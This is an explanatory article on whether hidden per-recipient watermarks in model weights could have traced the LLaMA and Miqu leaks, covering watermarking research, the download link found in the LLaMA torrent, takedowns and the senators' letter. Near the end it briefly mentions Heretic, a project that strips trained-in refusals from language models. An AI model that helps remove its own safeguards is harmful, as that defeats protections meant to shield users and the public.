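# Could marking each recipient's copy have traced the LLaMA and Miqu leaks?

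## What it means to mark each copy, and what was possible by early 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of large language models, and offered the model files to researchers who applied for them. Within days the files were on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model under the name Miqu. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Could the two companies have traced the leaks if each recipient's copy had carried a different hidden mark, and would knowing the source have changed what happened next?

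### Weights and gated release

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7 to 65 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the largest takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone who has that file can run the model without the developer's servers. They can also alter it by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning) or by setting the less important weights to zero (pruning).

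Another common alteration is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same 65 billion weights need only about 33 gigabytes, but each is rounded to the nearest of sixteen values. Smaller files run on cheaper hardware, so people who share models have good reason to quantize them, and the Miqu file was quantized. A mark in the weights therefore has to remain detectable after some rounding.

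A developer can keep a model's weights to itself and sell access over the internet, or publish them for everybody. Gated release is a middle option in which the developer gives the weights only to applicants or customers it has approved. Meta (2023) promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, under a noncommercial licence. Gating lets the developer choose who gets a copy from it, but afterwards only the licence and the recipient's fear of the consequences of breaking it restrict what happens to that copy. After the LLaMA leak, Fortune (2023) observed, anyone could download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they liked.

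### What a mark identifies

Film studios had to trace leaked copies before AI developers did. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, describes how Hollywood studios hide a different mark in each distributed copy of a film so that they can trace a pirated version to the person or company that received it. Marks in cinema screenings can also identify the theatre where somebody filmed the screen.

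The equivalent for a model is a per-recipient mark, a hidden identifier in the weights that differs in each recipient's copy. The identifier can be short, since ten bits distinguish 1,024 recipients and fourteen bits more than 16,000. In June 2023, two US senators asked Meta, among other things, how many people it had approved, in a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office released as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). For any plausible number, a few dozen bits would have been enough.

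An ownership mark is the same in every copy. If it turns up in an anonymous file, the developer can tell which base model the weights descend from. That can support a demand to take the file down, but it does not show which recipient leaked it. The word "watermark" covers both ownership marks and marks unique to each recipient's copy, and Mensch did not specify which he meant when he called the leaked Miqu copy "watermarked."

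Developers also have identifiers that are separate from the weights. Account logs show who downloaded the model and when. A personal download link, a web address issued to one approved recipient, identifies that recipient as long as it stays with the files. According to a discussion on GitHub (2023), the person who leaked LLaMA accidentally left their own link in the torrent. Such identifiers cost almost nothing, but a leaker can remove the link by deleting one text file, and if several hundred accounts downloaded identical weights, the logs alone cannot show which of them leaked the model.

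### Reading the mark

A developer can look for a mark in a suspect model in two ways. White-box reading extracts the mark from the weights, so the developer needs the file. Black-box reading needs only the model's answers. The developer trains the model beforehand to respond to odd prompts in a prearranged way, then sends those prompts to the suspect service and checks the replies. Black-box reading is the only option when someone runs a stolen model behind a website and never shows the weights.

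When a model leaks through a public torrent, the developer can download the file and check its weights for a mark. In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue for such white-box marks partly because altered copies of a model commonly resurface in a public forum, where the provider can inspect them. Both LLaMA and Miqu came out this way, so tracing them would not have required the harder task of black-box reading, which detects a mark from the model's outputs alone.

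### From the file to a person

Tracing a leak to its source requires linking the leaked file to the copy the developer issued, that copy to the account that received it, and that account to the person who leaked it. Each link needs its own evidence.

To trace a leaked model to an issued copy, the developer must read bits out of its weights and find that they match one issued code far better than chance allows. Suppose the developer has issued 1,000 copies with random 32-bit codes. If the bits read from an unrelated model are random, the chance that they exactly match one of those codes is about one in four million. Fine-tuning or quantization may flip some bits in a genuine copy, so the developer has to accept near matches too. This raises the risk of accusing the wrong recipient, but longer codes lower it. The developer must also keep the codes and the key for reading them secret, to rule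 out the possibility that somebody planted another recipient's code.

Tracing a marked copy to an account requires a register of which code went to which account. The register has to be made when the copies are issued, and an outsider who doubts the result will want some assurance that nobody edited it after the leak. Delivery logs help because they can confirm that the system sent that copy to that account.

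A mark can link a leaked file to an account, but linking the account to a person takes other evidence. The account holder may have uploaded the file, but so may a colleague with access to the same server or an intruder who copied it from there, and the leaked weights would carry the same mark in each case. To tell these people apart, an investigator needs login records, file-transfer logs or testimony, most of which the recipient holds and the developer lacks. In the Miqu case, Mistral's recipient was a company and, according to Mensch, the leaker worked there. A per-recipient mark would have identified the company but not the employee.

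So a mark and a register together cover the first two links. Attribution here means tracing a leaked copy to the recipient it was issued to, which does not prove that any particular person leaked it.

### Writing bits into a network by training

Researchers had been working on the first link for six years when Meta released LLaMA. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, presented what they believed to be the first attempt to hide a watermark in a neural network. Their host was an image classifier. They took one of its layers and averaged the layer's filters (small grids of weights) into a single list *w* of 576 numbers. A secret matrix *X* of random numbers, with one row for each hidden bit, served as the key. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies each number in the list by the corresponding entry in row *j* and adds up the results:

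b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji · w_i ≥ 0, and b_j = 0 otherwise.

In an unmarked network these sums fall on either side of zero and the string that comes out is noise. To write a chosen string, the owner adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ · E_R(w).

Here E₀ is the ordinary error on the task, E_R grows when the sums have the wrong signs for the chosen string, and λ (0.01 in the experiments) sets the strength of the penalty. A large network can perform about equally well with many different settings of its weights, and the penalty steers training towards one whose sums encode the string. Each bit depends on all 576 numbers, so no single weight looks odd, and damage to some of the weights usually leaves the sign of a sum unchanged.

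Anyone can reorder the filters of a layer and, with a matching change in the next layer, get a network with exactly the same outputs. Averaging over the filters also protects the mark from this change, because the averages do not depend on the order. In October 2023, researchers at Meta used function-preserving changes like this one to carry a mark.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images, the network misclassified 7.97% of the test images with a 256-bit mark and 8.04% without one. All 256 bits survived later fine-tuning. They also survived the removal of 65% of the weights in the marked layer, and removing 80% corrupted only two bits. Deliberately overwriting the mark with a second 256-bit mark did more damage in the smallest layer, where it flipped 30.9% of the first mark's bits in preliminary tests, but it flipped only 0.4% in the largest. Uchida and colleagues did not test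 quantization, which they expected to be milder than removing weights.

They foresaw that an owner could track individual copies by briefly fine-tuning a finished model with the penalty, using a different string for each recipient. Marking a finished network this way gave an error of 7.70%, against 7.66% for the same extra training without a mark. The main experiments showed that a mark can be written and read back, but they did not test telling recipients apart, because they all hid the same string, a row of ones.

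### Codes for recipients who pool their copies

Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) took up that task in *DeepMarks*. They also addressed a threat that arises only when copies differ, which is that several recipients can average their weights. The averaged model still works because the copies are the same apart from their marks, but each mark becomes fainter. The simplest design gives every user a separate direction in the space of possible marks, and averaging *K* copies shrinks each user's signal to 1/*K* of its strength. In a test with 30 users, seven of whom pooled their copies, no detection threshold caught all seven without also accusing an innocent user.

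The remedy in *DeepMarks* is to let the codes overlap in a planned way. Every position in the code has its own direction, and a user's mark contains +1 times that direction where the code has a 1 and −1 times it where the code has a 0. As in the earlier method, a training penalty pulls the weights towards the mark and a secret matrix reads it back. Any position that scores above 0.85 counts as a 1. When two users average their copies, positions where both have a 1 still score 1, and positions where they differ cancel to 0. Only the shared ones remain. A small worked example has seven users, of whom users 6 and 7 collude:

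| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of user 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Code of user 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score of the averaged copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bits the owner reads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The codes come from block design, a branch of combinatorics, which guarantees that every group up to a certain size shares 1s in a different set of positions. No other pair among the seven shares 1s only in positions 1 and 2, so the owner can name both colluders.

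The full test used 31 users with 31-position codes, on small image classifiers for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. Across 10,000 randomly drawn groups of each size, the owner identified every colluder and accused nobody else as long as five or fewer took part. With larger groups, the detection rate dropped, eventually to 19.35%, and false accusations appeared. By Chen and colleagues' formula, codes of about 180 positions would in theory serve roughly a thousand users with the same resistance to groups of five.

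Tracing the LLaMA and Miqu leaks would probably not have required this protection. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that several recipients combined their copies before either leak, and any set of distinct codes is enough against a single leaker, provided the developer can get them into the weights.

### Why this did not yet amount to a method for LLaMA

That proviso was a problem in February 2023 because both methods train every copy separately. Chen and colleagues retrained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), found that 5 were enough, and called the overhead negligible. That is fair for a small image classifier, but the largest LLaMA models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words), according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Five passes over that much text would take about five times the compute of the original training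 run for each recipient.

A developer would have tried something much shorter. The survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) estimates that ordinary full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA takes several GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day's work for one graphics processor. A thousand recipients would need several thousand GPU-days for the smallest model alone, and the largest has nine times as many weights. Later techniques needed less computation. With QLoRA, which trains a small add-on to a quantized model, one processor can fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model in about 24 hours. Fernandez and colleagues call marking by training computationally infeasible for large models and growing numbers of users. That seems about right for a free release to researchers around the world, but it is probably too strong for a company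 with a handful of early customers, where the amount of computation alone would not have ruled the method out.

The more serious gap was the lack of evidence that these methods would work on a model like LLaMA. The network in the 2017 experiments had roughly 1.2 million weights, so the largest LLaMA was more than 50,000 times its size. Both methods had hidden their marks in convolutional layers, which LLaMA, a transformer, does not have. Uchida and colleagues thought their approach would work on other kinds of network, and a bigger model ought to have more room for a few dozen bits. But when Fernandez and colleagues reviewed the field in October 2023, the largest language model they found in any such test had about 300 million weights. They wrote that nobody had shown how these marks would affect the quality of generated text or how well they would last in a large language model, and they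 called the feasibility of existing methods at LLaMA's scale an open question. A developer who wanted per-recipient marks in February 2023 would have had to do that research first.

Uchida and colleagues tried to write their mark directly into the weights of a finished network, without further training. A gentle adjustment got about a third of the bits wrong, and one strong enough to get every bit right raised the network's error from 8.04% to 10.57%. Their mark was designed to withstand later changes, however. A developer who only needed to trace exact copies could have altered the last binary digit of a few thousand weights in each recipient's file, with no training and hardly any effect on the model. That mark would have remained if the leaker uploaded the file unchanged, but quantizing the file first would have destroyed it, because quantization discards the last digits.

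## February and March 2023: how LLaMA was handed out and leaked

Whether such a simple mark would have been enough to trace the LLaMA leak depends on how Meta delivered the files and what the leaker did to them before sharing them. Much is known about both, mostly because one person who downloaded the leaked files wrote down what he found.

### From application to download

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and began taking applications. Applicants filled in a Google form and, once approved, received an email with a signed link, according to the README (the page of instructions) that Touvron and colleagues published with the code.

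Meta's checks on applicants may not have been strict. The Decoder noted numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without much questioning. Those are impressions from anonymous users, and nobody outside Meta knows how many applications it refused. Weak checks would make tracing harder, because a record linking a copy to an applicant helps only if the developer knows who the applicant was.

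A signed link is a web address that ends in a cryptographic signature. The server checks the signature before it sends a file but requires no password, so anybody with the complete address can use it. Recipients pasted the link into a short script from Meta and ran it. The script replaced an asterisk in the link with one file path after another, such as "65B/consolidated.00.pth". One link could therefore fetch all four models, although by default the script fetched only the smallest and recipients had to edit a line to get the others. The larger models came in two, four and eight parts. After each download, the script compared the files with a list of checksums fetched from the same server.

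This procedure left the recipient's personal link in plain text in a small file on their computer. Anyone who later shared the whole folder could easily share that file too.

### The torrent and the pull request

The leak began on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user called "llamanon" leaked the model by posting a torrent in a long-running thread about AI chatbots. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another instead of from a central server. Once a few people have the whole file, neither the first uploader nor the developer can withdraw it.

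Sources disagree about the day the link was posted. Analytics India Magazine puts the post at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, 2 March. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates it to Friday, 3 March, as does CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Time zones do not explain the difference, because Thursday evening in India was Thursday morning in the United States. The later date may be when the link started to spread.

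The accounts also differ on what leaked first. Analytics India Magazine says that llamanon released the 7-billion-weight and 65-billion-weight models, while the article *Runaway LLaMA* describes a link to the entire package. By 4 March, a torrent with all four sizes was circulating. The smallest and largest models may have leaked before the other two, or the magazine may have described only part of the torrent.

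Somebody then submitted a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's files, to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub. In the title, they suggested using a torrent to "save bandwidth", and they put the torrent link next to the link to Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine took this as a joke mocking the application process, and mentioned a second pull request with a torrent of an "alternate set of weights".

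If the leaker had opened the first pull request, the GitHub account would have been another lead. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* reported that the leaker did open it, but the article is not reliable on this point. It credits the alleged leaker with describing the repository as "a minimal, hackable, and readable example", a description that appears in Meta's README. Anyone who had seen the torrent link on 4chan could have opened the pull request.

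Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice and other outlets, it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy. That wording could refer to an applicant who misled Meta or to people who downloaded the torrent without applying. When The Verge asked where the leak came from, Meta refused to answer.

### The download link inside the torrent

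The most detailed account comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023) and published the transcript of an interview he gave The Verge on 6 March. When he saw that the torrent would take more than 16 hours to download, he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link, which he took to be the link Meta had sent to the leaker. He used it to download the models straight from Meta's server at up to 220 megabytes per second, and could start experimenting with them within about half an hour.

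Presser then announced the link publicly and published a script, *llama-dl* (2023), that used it to download all four models. He timed the download at a little over 19 minutes. In the script's notes, he wrote that he was shocked nobody else seemed to have noticed the link or that it still worked. He expected Meta to shut it off, and he estimated that Meta did so within two hours of his announcement. At 2:43 a.m. US Central time on 5 March, he added a notice that the link no longer worked.

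By then Presser had his own copy of the files. He uploaded them to a Cloudflare storage service that does not charge download fees, which are the usual obstacle to giving away very large files. At 3:58 a.m., 75 minutes after the first notice, he announced that the script worked again, now from his mirror. The mirror was slower than Meta's server but several times faster than the torrent. He assumed that thousands of people used it.

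Meta disabled the link quickly once it was widely known, but this hardly affected the spread of the model. By then the link had been in a public torrent for about two days, or nearly three if the leak began on the Thursday. Either nobody at Meta had looked through the torrent's files, or somebody had found the link and left it working. A mark in the weights would have been no quicker, since the developer would also have had to download the leaked files and examine them to find it.

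Presser thought Meta could tell whose link it was. He imagined that an employee approved each applicant and generated a link from an internal dashboard, so Meta had a list of all the links it had sent and needed only to find the matching one. This was a guess about how the system worked, though a sensible one. A signed link does not have to contain anyone's name, so the match depends on a record of which link went to which email address. Meta emailed the links, so it probably kept such a record. Presser called the link unique to the leaker, but he had no second recipient's link to compare it with. Several applicants may have received the same link, in which case it would have identified only a group. Meta is not known to have confirmed that it could make the match or that it tried.

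### Was there also a mark in the weights?

Analytics India Magazine instead reported that the leaker had left a "unique identifier code in the leaked model", and that the code was there specifically to track down leakers. Taken literally, that describes a per-recipient mark. The magazine did not explain where in the model the code was or how anybody had found it. Its report came out after the weekend when Presser publicised the link, and it most likely describes the link in the torrent as though it were part of the model.

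The claim can be partly tested, because individually marked copies cannot be identical files. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different checksum. If two approved recipients downloaded the same model and their checksums matched, their copies did not carry different marks. Comparing the models' answers would not reliably show this, since a good mark hardly affects them.

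Presser compared the files he had downloaded from Meta's server with those in the torrent. A torrent comes with a checksum for every piece, and when he pointed a torrent program at his download folder, the program accepted the files and began sharing them at once. He concluded that the two sets were identical. This is good evidence that the leaker had not altered the weights. It also makes it unlikely that Meta's server added a new mark at every download, because the leaker and Presser had downloaded the files separately. But the match cannot show whether Meta marked each recipient's copy, because both downloads used the leaker's link and so would have carried the leaker's mark.

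Comparing the leak with another recipient's copy is more useful. The Verge reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, had compared the leaked version with the official model distributed by Meta and confirmed that they matched. If he compared checksums, and Meta had sent the official copy to somebody other than the leaker, the match all but rules out individual marks in the files he checked. But The Verge did not explain his method, and he may have compared file sizes or the models' answers, which would match even if the copies were marked.

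Meta's own checksums are harder to interpret. Every recipient's script requested the same file paths and checked the weights against a list in the same place on the server. If the weights had differed between recipients, the lists would have had to differ too, and the server would have had to select the right files and list based on each recipient's link. That is possible, but storing a full copy for each recipient would have been expensive. Presser's file list adds up to 235 gigabytes for the four models, so copies for a thousand recipients would have taken up 235 terabytes. Meta could have reduced this by marking only one part of each model. The script contains no evidence that it did, but doesn't rule it out.

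llama.cpp, a popular program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers, provides further evidence. On 23 March 2023, *Revert "Delete SHA256SUMS for now"* (Walter and Rusnak, 2023) restored a public list of checksums for the original files, with one for each of the fifteen weight files across the four model sizes. The llama.cpp instructions were to check all downloaded model files against this single list before reporting a problem.

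It is unclear whose copies the checksums came from. The same instructions referred people who still needed the model to a pull request on Meta's page, apparently the one with the torrent, so the list may describe the leaked files. But it also let approved recipients easily compare their copies with everybody else's. If Meta had marked each copy individually, recipients who checked their official downloads would have found that at least one file failed, and its checksum would have differed between recipients. Nobody seems to have reported this, but the lack of reports is weaker evidence than a documented comparison between two named recipients would be. Two recipients who still have their original downloads could settle the question in minutes.

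Every recipient very likely got the same weights. Di Ferrante's match and the shared checksum list both suggest this, and Meta's own researchers were still describing marks at LLaMA's scale as an open question in October. The identifier in the LLaMA leak was almost certainly the link.

### What a mark would have added

Suppose that Meta had given each recipient a slightly different copy. Because the leaker shared the files unaltered and unquantized, nearly any mark would have been readable, even one hidden in the last binary digits of the weights. In the events as Presser described them, the mark would have led to the account that the link already pointed to. A mark becomes more useful if the leaker had behaved differently:

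| What the leaker might have done | Account indicated by the link | Account indicated by a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Shared the files with their own link, as Presser believed | The leaker's | The leaker's |
| Removed the link first | None | The leaker's |
| Replaced it with another recipient's link | The other recipient's | The leaker's |
| Downloaded the model with another recipient's link and left it in | The other recipient's | The other recipient's |
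| Copied only the weights from a colleague's computer | None | The colleague's |

Removing the link is the most important case, because a slightly more careful leaker would have done it. Meta would then have had only its server logs, which would have narrowed the search to accounts that had downloaded the leaked models between 24 February and the first days of March. If the smallest and largest models did leak first, a recipient who had downloaded only those two would have stood out. Otherwise the list could have been long, whereas a mark in the leaked copy would have pointed to one account.

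A mark would also have helped Meta detect a planted link. The link was a line of text, so anyone who got hold of a colleague's link could have pasted it into the torrent to frame them. If the weights came from the culprit's own download, the mark and the link would have pointed to different people, and Meta would have known that something was wrong. A match would not have ruled out framing, because a culprit who downloaded the model through the colleague's link would have received the colleague's marked copy.

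Presser's downloads show how easily one person's copy could carry another person's mark. He got the weights from Meta's server through a link that Meta had issued to the original leaker. If Meta had marked the files by recipient, his copy would have carried the leaker's mark, and so would the copies of everybody who used his script before Meta shut the link or his mirror afterwards. In this case, the mark would have correctly identified the source of the original leak. But if Presser had found the link in a forwarded email and been the first to publish the weights, the mark would have identified a recipient who may only have been careless.

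A mark could have shown whether the copies that circulated after the first few days came from one leak or several, which the link could not. Presser's mirror contained the weights, settings and checksum lists but not the leaker's script, so files from it had no link attached. CyberScoop described a variety of torrents by then, and Analytics India Magazine's "alternate set of weights" may have been a converted version of the same leak or may have come from another recipient. If all these copies had carried the same mark, Meta would have known that they came from a single leak, whereas different marks would have meant that more than one approved recipient had independently given the model away. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to continue with gated release, because turning away one bad applicant would not solve a problem that several had caused.

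A mark could not have made up for a poor application process. If an applicant gave a false name and a disposable email address, both the link and the mark would have led only to that address. Meta would have needed the email provider's help, and possibly a court order, to get any further. A mark also could not have distinguished an honest researcher from someone who had broken into their mailbox.

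### Whether Meta identified the recipient

No court record or later statement by Meta staff seems to name the recipient or show that Meta identified or punished anyone for the original leak. Analytics India Magazine inferred from the torrent's continued availability that Meta had taken no action in the first few days. This was weak evidence, because Meta could not withdraw a torrent, and by Presser's account it had already shut off the link. Meta's visible response was to file copyright notices against people who hosted copies. It could have dealt with the leaker privately, for example by cancelling their access or complaining to their employer, and outsiders might not have heard about it.

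Meta's public silence therefore does not show that it failed to find the account. If it kept ordinary records of its own emails, it could probably have identified the account from the link. If it did, it either chose not to act publicly or found that the account did not lead to a person it could act against. A mark pointing to the same account would not have changed either outcome.

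## March to July 2023: takedowns, the Senate letter and Llama 2

Meta never said publicly who had leaked LLaMA, but it did try to have copies taken down. On 20 March 2023, about two and a half weeks after the torrent appeared, OpSec Online wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) listed a single address, for llama-dl, the script Presser had published for downloading the models without the torrent. OpSec stated that it had reviewed a representative number of the project's forks, which are copies made by other GitHub users, and believed that most or all infringed as much as the original. GitHub processed the notice the next day against 403 repositories, including the original.

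Presser's project was a short script that fetched the weights from his Cloudflare storage, which OpSec did not list. Anyone who had already saved the script could keep using it for as long as the mirror stayed up, and the mirror had by then been running for 15 days. Meta may have written to Cloudflare separately, though no such notice seems to be public.

Meta also complained to Hugging Face, a site where people publish models and run demonstrations of them. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced that Meta had requested the removal of a Space, a small web application, that offered the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. He said that Hugging Face was investigating, asked both Meta and the Space's owner to respond in public, and linked to a discussion on a second LLaMA repository. A reader replied that the link was dead. Hugging Face or the second repository's owner may already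 have removed that repository by then.

### Why a takedown needs an address and not a name

Meta's notice to GitHub relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. A website that stores its users' files risks liability when those files infringe copyright, and a single claim can bring damages of up to $150,000. Under the DMCA, the site avoids that liability if it follows a set procedure, which GitHub describes in its *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*.

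The copyright owner first sends GitHub a complaint that identifies the work and gives the address of the infringing copy. The sender must declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act for the owner. GitHub checks that the complaint is complete but leaves the parties to settle whether it is valid. The user gets about one business day to make changes if the complaint covers only part of a repository, but GitHub disables the repository without that delay if the complaint covers all of it. The user can then send a counter-notice, and GitHub restores the material unless the owner shows within 10 to 14 days that it has filed a lawsuit.

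The takedown procedure does not require anyone to know how the material leaked. Meta needed the address of a copy and a claim to own the work, so its notice about llama-dl would have been the same whoever had leaked the model. As far as anyone knows, Presser was not the leaker.

A per-recipient mark would have added nothing to Meta's takedown notices. An ownership mark would work just as well when a developer needs to prove which model a file came from, and Meta hardly needed even that in March 2023, because people openly labelled their copies LLaMA.

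The DMCA also forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to a work, and GitHub handles complaints about circumvention separately. Meta could perhaps have argued that its signed link was such a measure, but it made no such complaint. By the time of the notice, the link was dead and Presser's script used his mirror. A hidden mark would not have supported a circumvention complaint, because it does not control access.

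Notice and takedown works when the company hosting a copy wants to keep its legal protection. A torrent has no such host, so Meta would have had to stop the people sharing the files one by one. A website that lists torrents can delete a link, but somebody else can post it again. Authors who sued Meta over the use of their books to train LLaMA said the leaked models had continued to circulate, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI admissibility and infringement in the two US class actions* (2024).

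### The counter-notice and copyright in weights

Presser disputed the takedown. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report, the affected user sent a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta apparently took no further legal action. GitHub restores material whenever the copyright claimant fails to sue in time, whatever it thinks of the counter-notice, so the restoration was not a ruling in Presser's favour.

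Still, the argument is serious. US copyright protects what human authors create, but not the functional aspects of a work. A model's weights are billions of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts to reduce a measure of error, and no engineer picks any of them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that copyright probably does not cover weights, because they may lack a human author and, even if they have one, are likely to count as functional artefacts.

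Meta could reply that its researchers chose the training data and the model's design, much as a photographer chooses the subject and the light before the camera records the picture. But most of those choices were meant to make the model perform better, which again raises the objection that weights are functional.

No US court seems to have decided whether Meta has any copyright in LLaMA's weights. Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* describes a case in which Sarah Silverman and other authors claimed that LLaMA was itself a derivative work of their books. The court rejected that claim, but it concerned the authors' copyright in their books, not Meta's rights in the weights.

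Meta has continued to assert rights in its later models. Its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) requires anyone who passes the model on to include a Meta copyright notice. Meta has also acted against altered versions. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that a company representing Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a free-software project that removes the refusals developers train into language models. Heretic then took down all the Llama derivatives in the repositories it controlled.

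Techyon's article summarises the project's own statement, and the notice does not seem to be public. Meta may have relied on copyright, the licence or both. Because Heretic complied, no court had to consider whether Meta was right. The project also set up a mirror of its software in Germany and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any single provider. Heretic published its work openly under its own name, so Meta did not need a mark to find it.

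### What Meta could have done with a name

If the link, or a mark in the weights, had led Meta to one recipient in the first days of March, Meta could have sued that recipient for breaking its research licence. Presser and the people who used his mirror had not received the model under that licence.

Whether copyright protects model weights matters because a copyright owner can sue strangers, whereas a contract binds only those who agreed to it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* draws on a distinction in US law between conditions and covenants in a licence. If permission to use a copyrighted work depends on a condition, breaking that condition can be copyright infringement. A covenant is only a promise, and breaking it is a breach of contract. If weights have no copyright, breaking Meta's conditions would not infringe it, and Meta would have to rely on the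 contract. Meta could have enforced the contract against the original recipient without a court having to decide whether copyright protects weights.

The claim would not have been easy to win, though. US copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about how far this applies to contracts. Meta would also have had to show how the recipient had broken the agreement. If a colleague or an intruder had uploaded the files, the recipient might not have broken it unless it required them to keep the files secure.

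Meta might have had to sue a recipient's employer instead of the recipient. In the Llama 2 licence, Meta defined the licensee as the person who accepts the terms, or their employer if they accept on its behalf. If the terms for the first LLaMA were similar, the licensee might have been a university. Meta would also have struggled to prove that it lost money, since it had given the model away.

A successful claim could have led to damages and an order to stop sharing the model. The order would have bound the recipient and anyone working with them, but not the strangers who had already downloaded the files. So a lawsuit could have reduced circulation only if the torrent still depended on the leaker.

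For a short period, stopping the leaker could have stopped the spread. Until the person who starts a torrent has sent out every piece at least once, nobody else can finish the download, and if that person goes offline the torrent may stall. Presser expected his download to take more than 16 hours, which suggests that this period lasted less than a day, and perhaps only a few hours. In that time, Meta would have had to notice the post on 4chan, download enough of the weights to read the mark, look it up in a register, reach the recipient and get them to stop. No court would have acted that fast, but a phone call might have worked if the recipient was the leaker and was willing to cooperate. Meta took about two days to shut off the leaker's download link.

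Meta could also have refused to give the recipient any more models. This is the simplest sanction because it would not have required going to court. It would have stopped the same account from obtaining the next gated model, but it would not have removed the copies of LLaMA already in circulation. It would also have lost most of its value in July, when Meta began offering Llama 2 on much broader terms. The threat of losing access might have discouraged the leaker beforehand.

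Presser's case gives some idea of how Meta might have treated a known leaker. Presser had publicised his mirror and discussed it with The Verge. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, anyone who disputes a takedown must give a physical address, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court and agree to accept legal papers from the other side. Presser had distributed all four models, and by sending his counter-notice he agreed in writing to where Meta could sue him, but Meta apparently chose not to.

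Doubts about copyright may explain this. Presser had used a link issued to somebody else and may never have agreed to Meta's licence, so Meta would probably have had to rely on copyright, and losing would have weakened its position for every later model. The original recipient, if identified, would have been a somewhat better defendant, because Meta could have argued breach of contract instead. But Meta might still not have sued, since a lawsuit against either of them would not have recovered the leaked copies, and suing a researcher would have been awkward for a company promoting open research.

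### What the senators asked

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. Blumenthal was the chair of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), and Hawley was its ranking member. They asked Zuckerberg nine questions and requested answers by 15 June.

The two senators granted that open models help outside researchers find flaws and can stop a few large companies from dominating the field. But they thought Meta had taken too little care. As an example, they wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They also pointed out that a company can update a model on its own servers when people abuse it, whereas a model that anyone can download stays available to criminals.

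Several of the senators' questions were about how Meta handled the weights. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, which "technical and administrative safeguards" it had used to prevent public dissemination, and which others it had considered. They also asked how it had tracked the "distribution, repurposing, and end use" of LLaMA since the release, and requested copies of any takedown notices. Other questions were whether Meta had changed its practices because of the leak and whether it had considered offering access through its own servers instead. The rest covered risk assessment, Meta's policy on releasing future models, protection against abuse and the use of customers' data in training. The senators did not ask who had leaked the model or whether Meta had tried to find out.

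If Meta had marked each recipient's copy, it could have given the senators concrete information about safeguards and tracking. It could have said that each copy had its own code, that it had read the code in the leaked files, and that the circulating copies came from one recipient or several. Meta has not publicly claimed any of this.

Even so, this would have been only a partial answer. The senators asked about measures to *prevent* dissemination, and a mark does not stop anyone from copying a file. Their question about end use mostly concerned fraud and spam. A mark shows which recipient's copy a spammer's model came from, but not who the spammer is.

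The letter can also be read as an objection to the release itself. The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and called the model's appearance on the torrent network predictable. They wrote that "Meta should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", and they described its distribution of the model as "unrestrained and permissive". Senator Josh Hawley's office repeated this criticism in its press release, quoting the complaint about "seemingly minimal" protections. If the leak was a foreseeable result of Meta's decision, it matters much less which recipient was responsible.

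This second reading fits more of the letter. Naming the recipient might even have helped the senators' case. If the recipient had applied under a false identity, that would have confirmed that Meta's checks were weak. If they were a genuine researcher at a respected laboratory, the senators could have argued that no amount of checking makes it safe to hand out weights. But a known culprit might have softened the criticism by making Meta look less like a careless publisher and more like the victim of a broken promise, though it would not have answered the complaint that Meta should have expected a leak.

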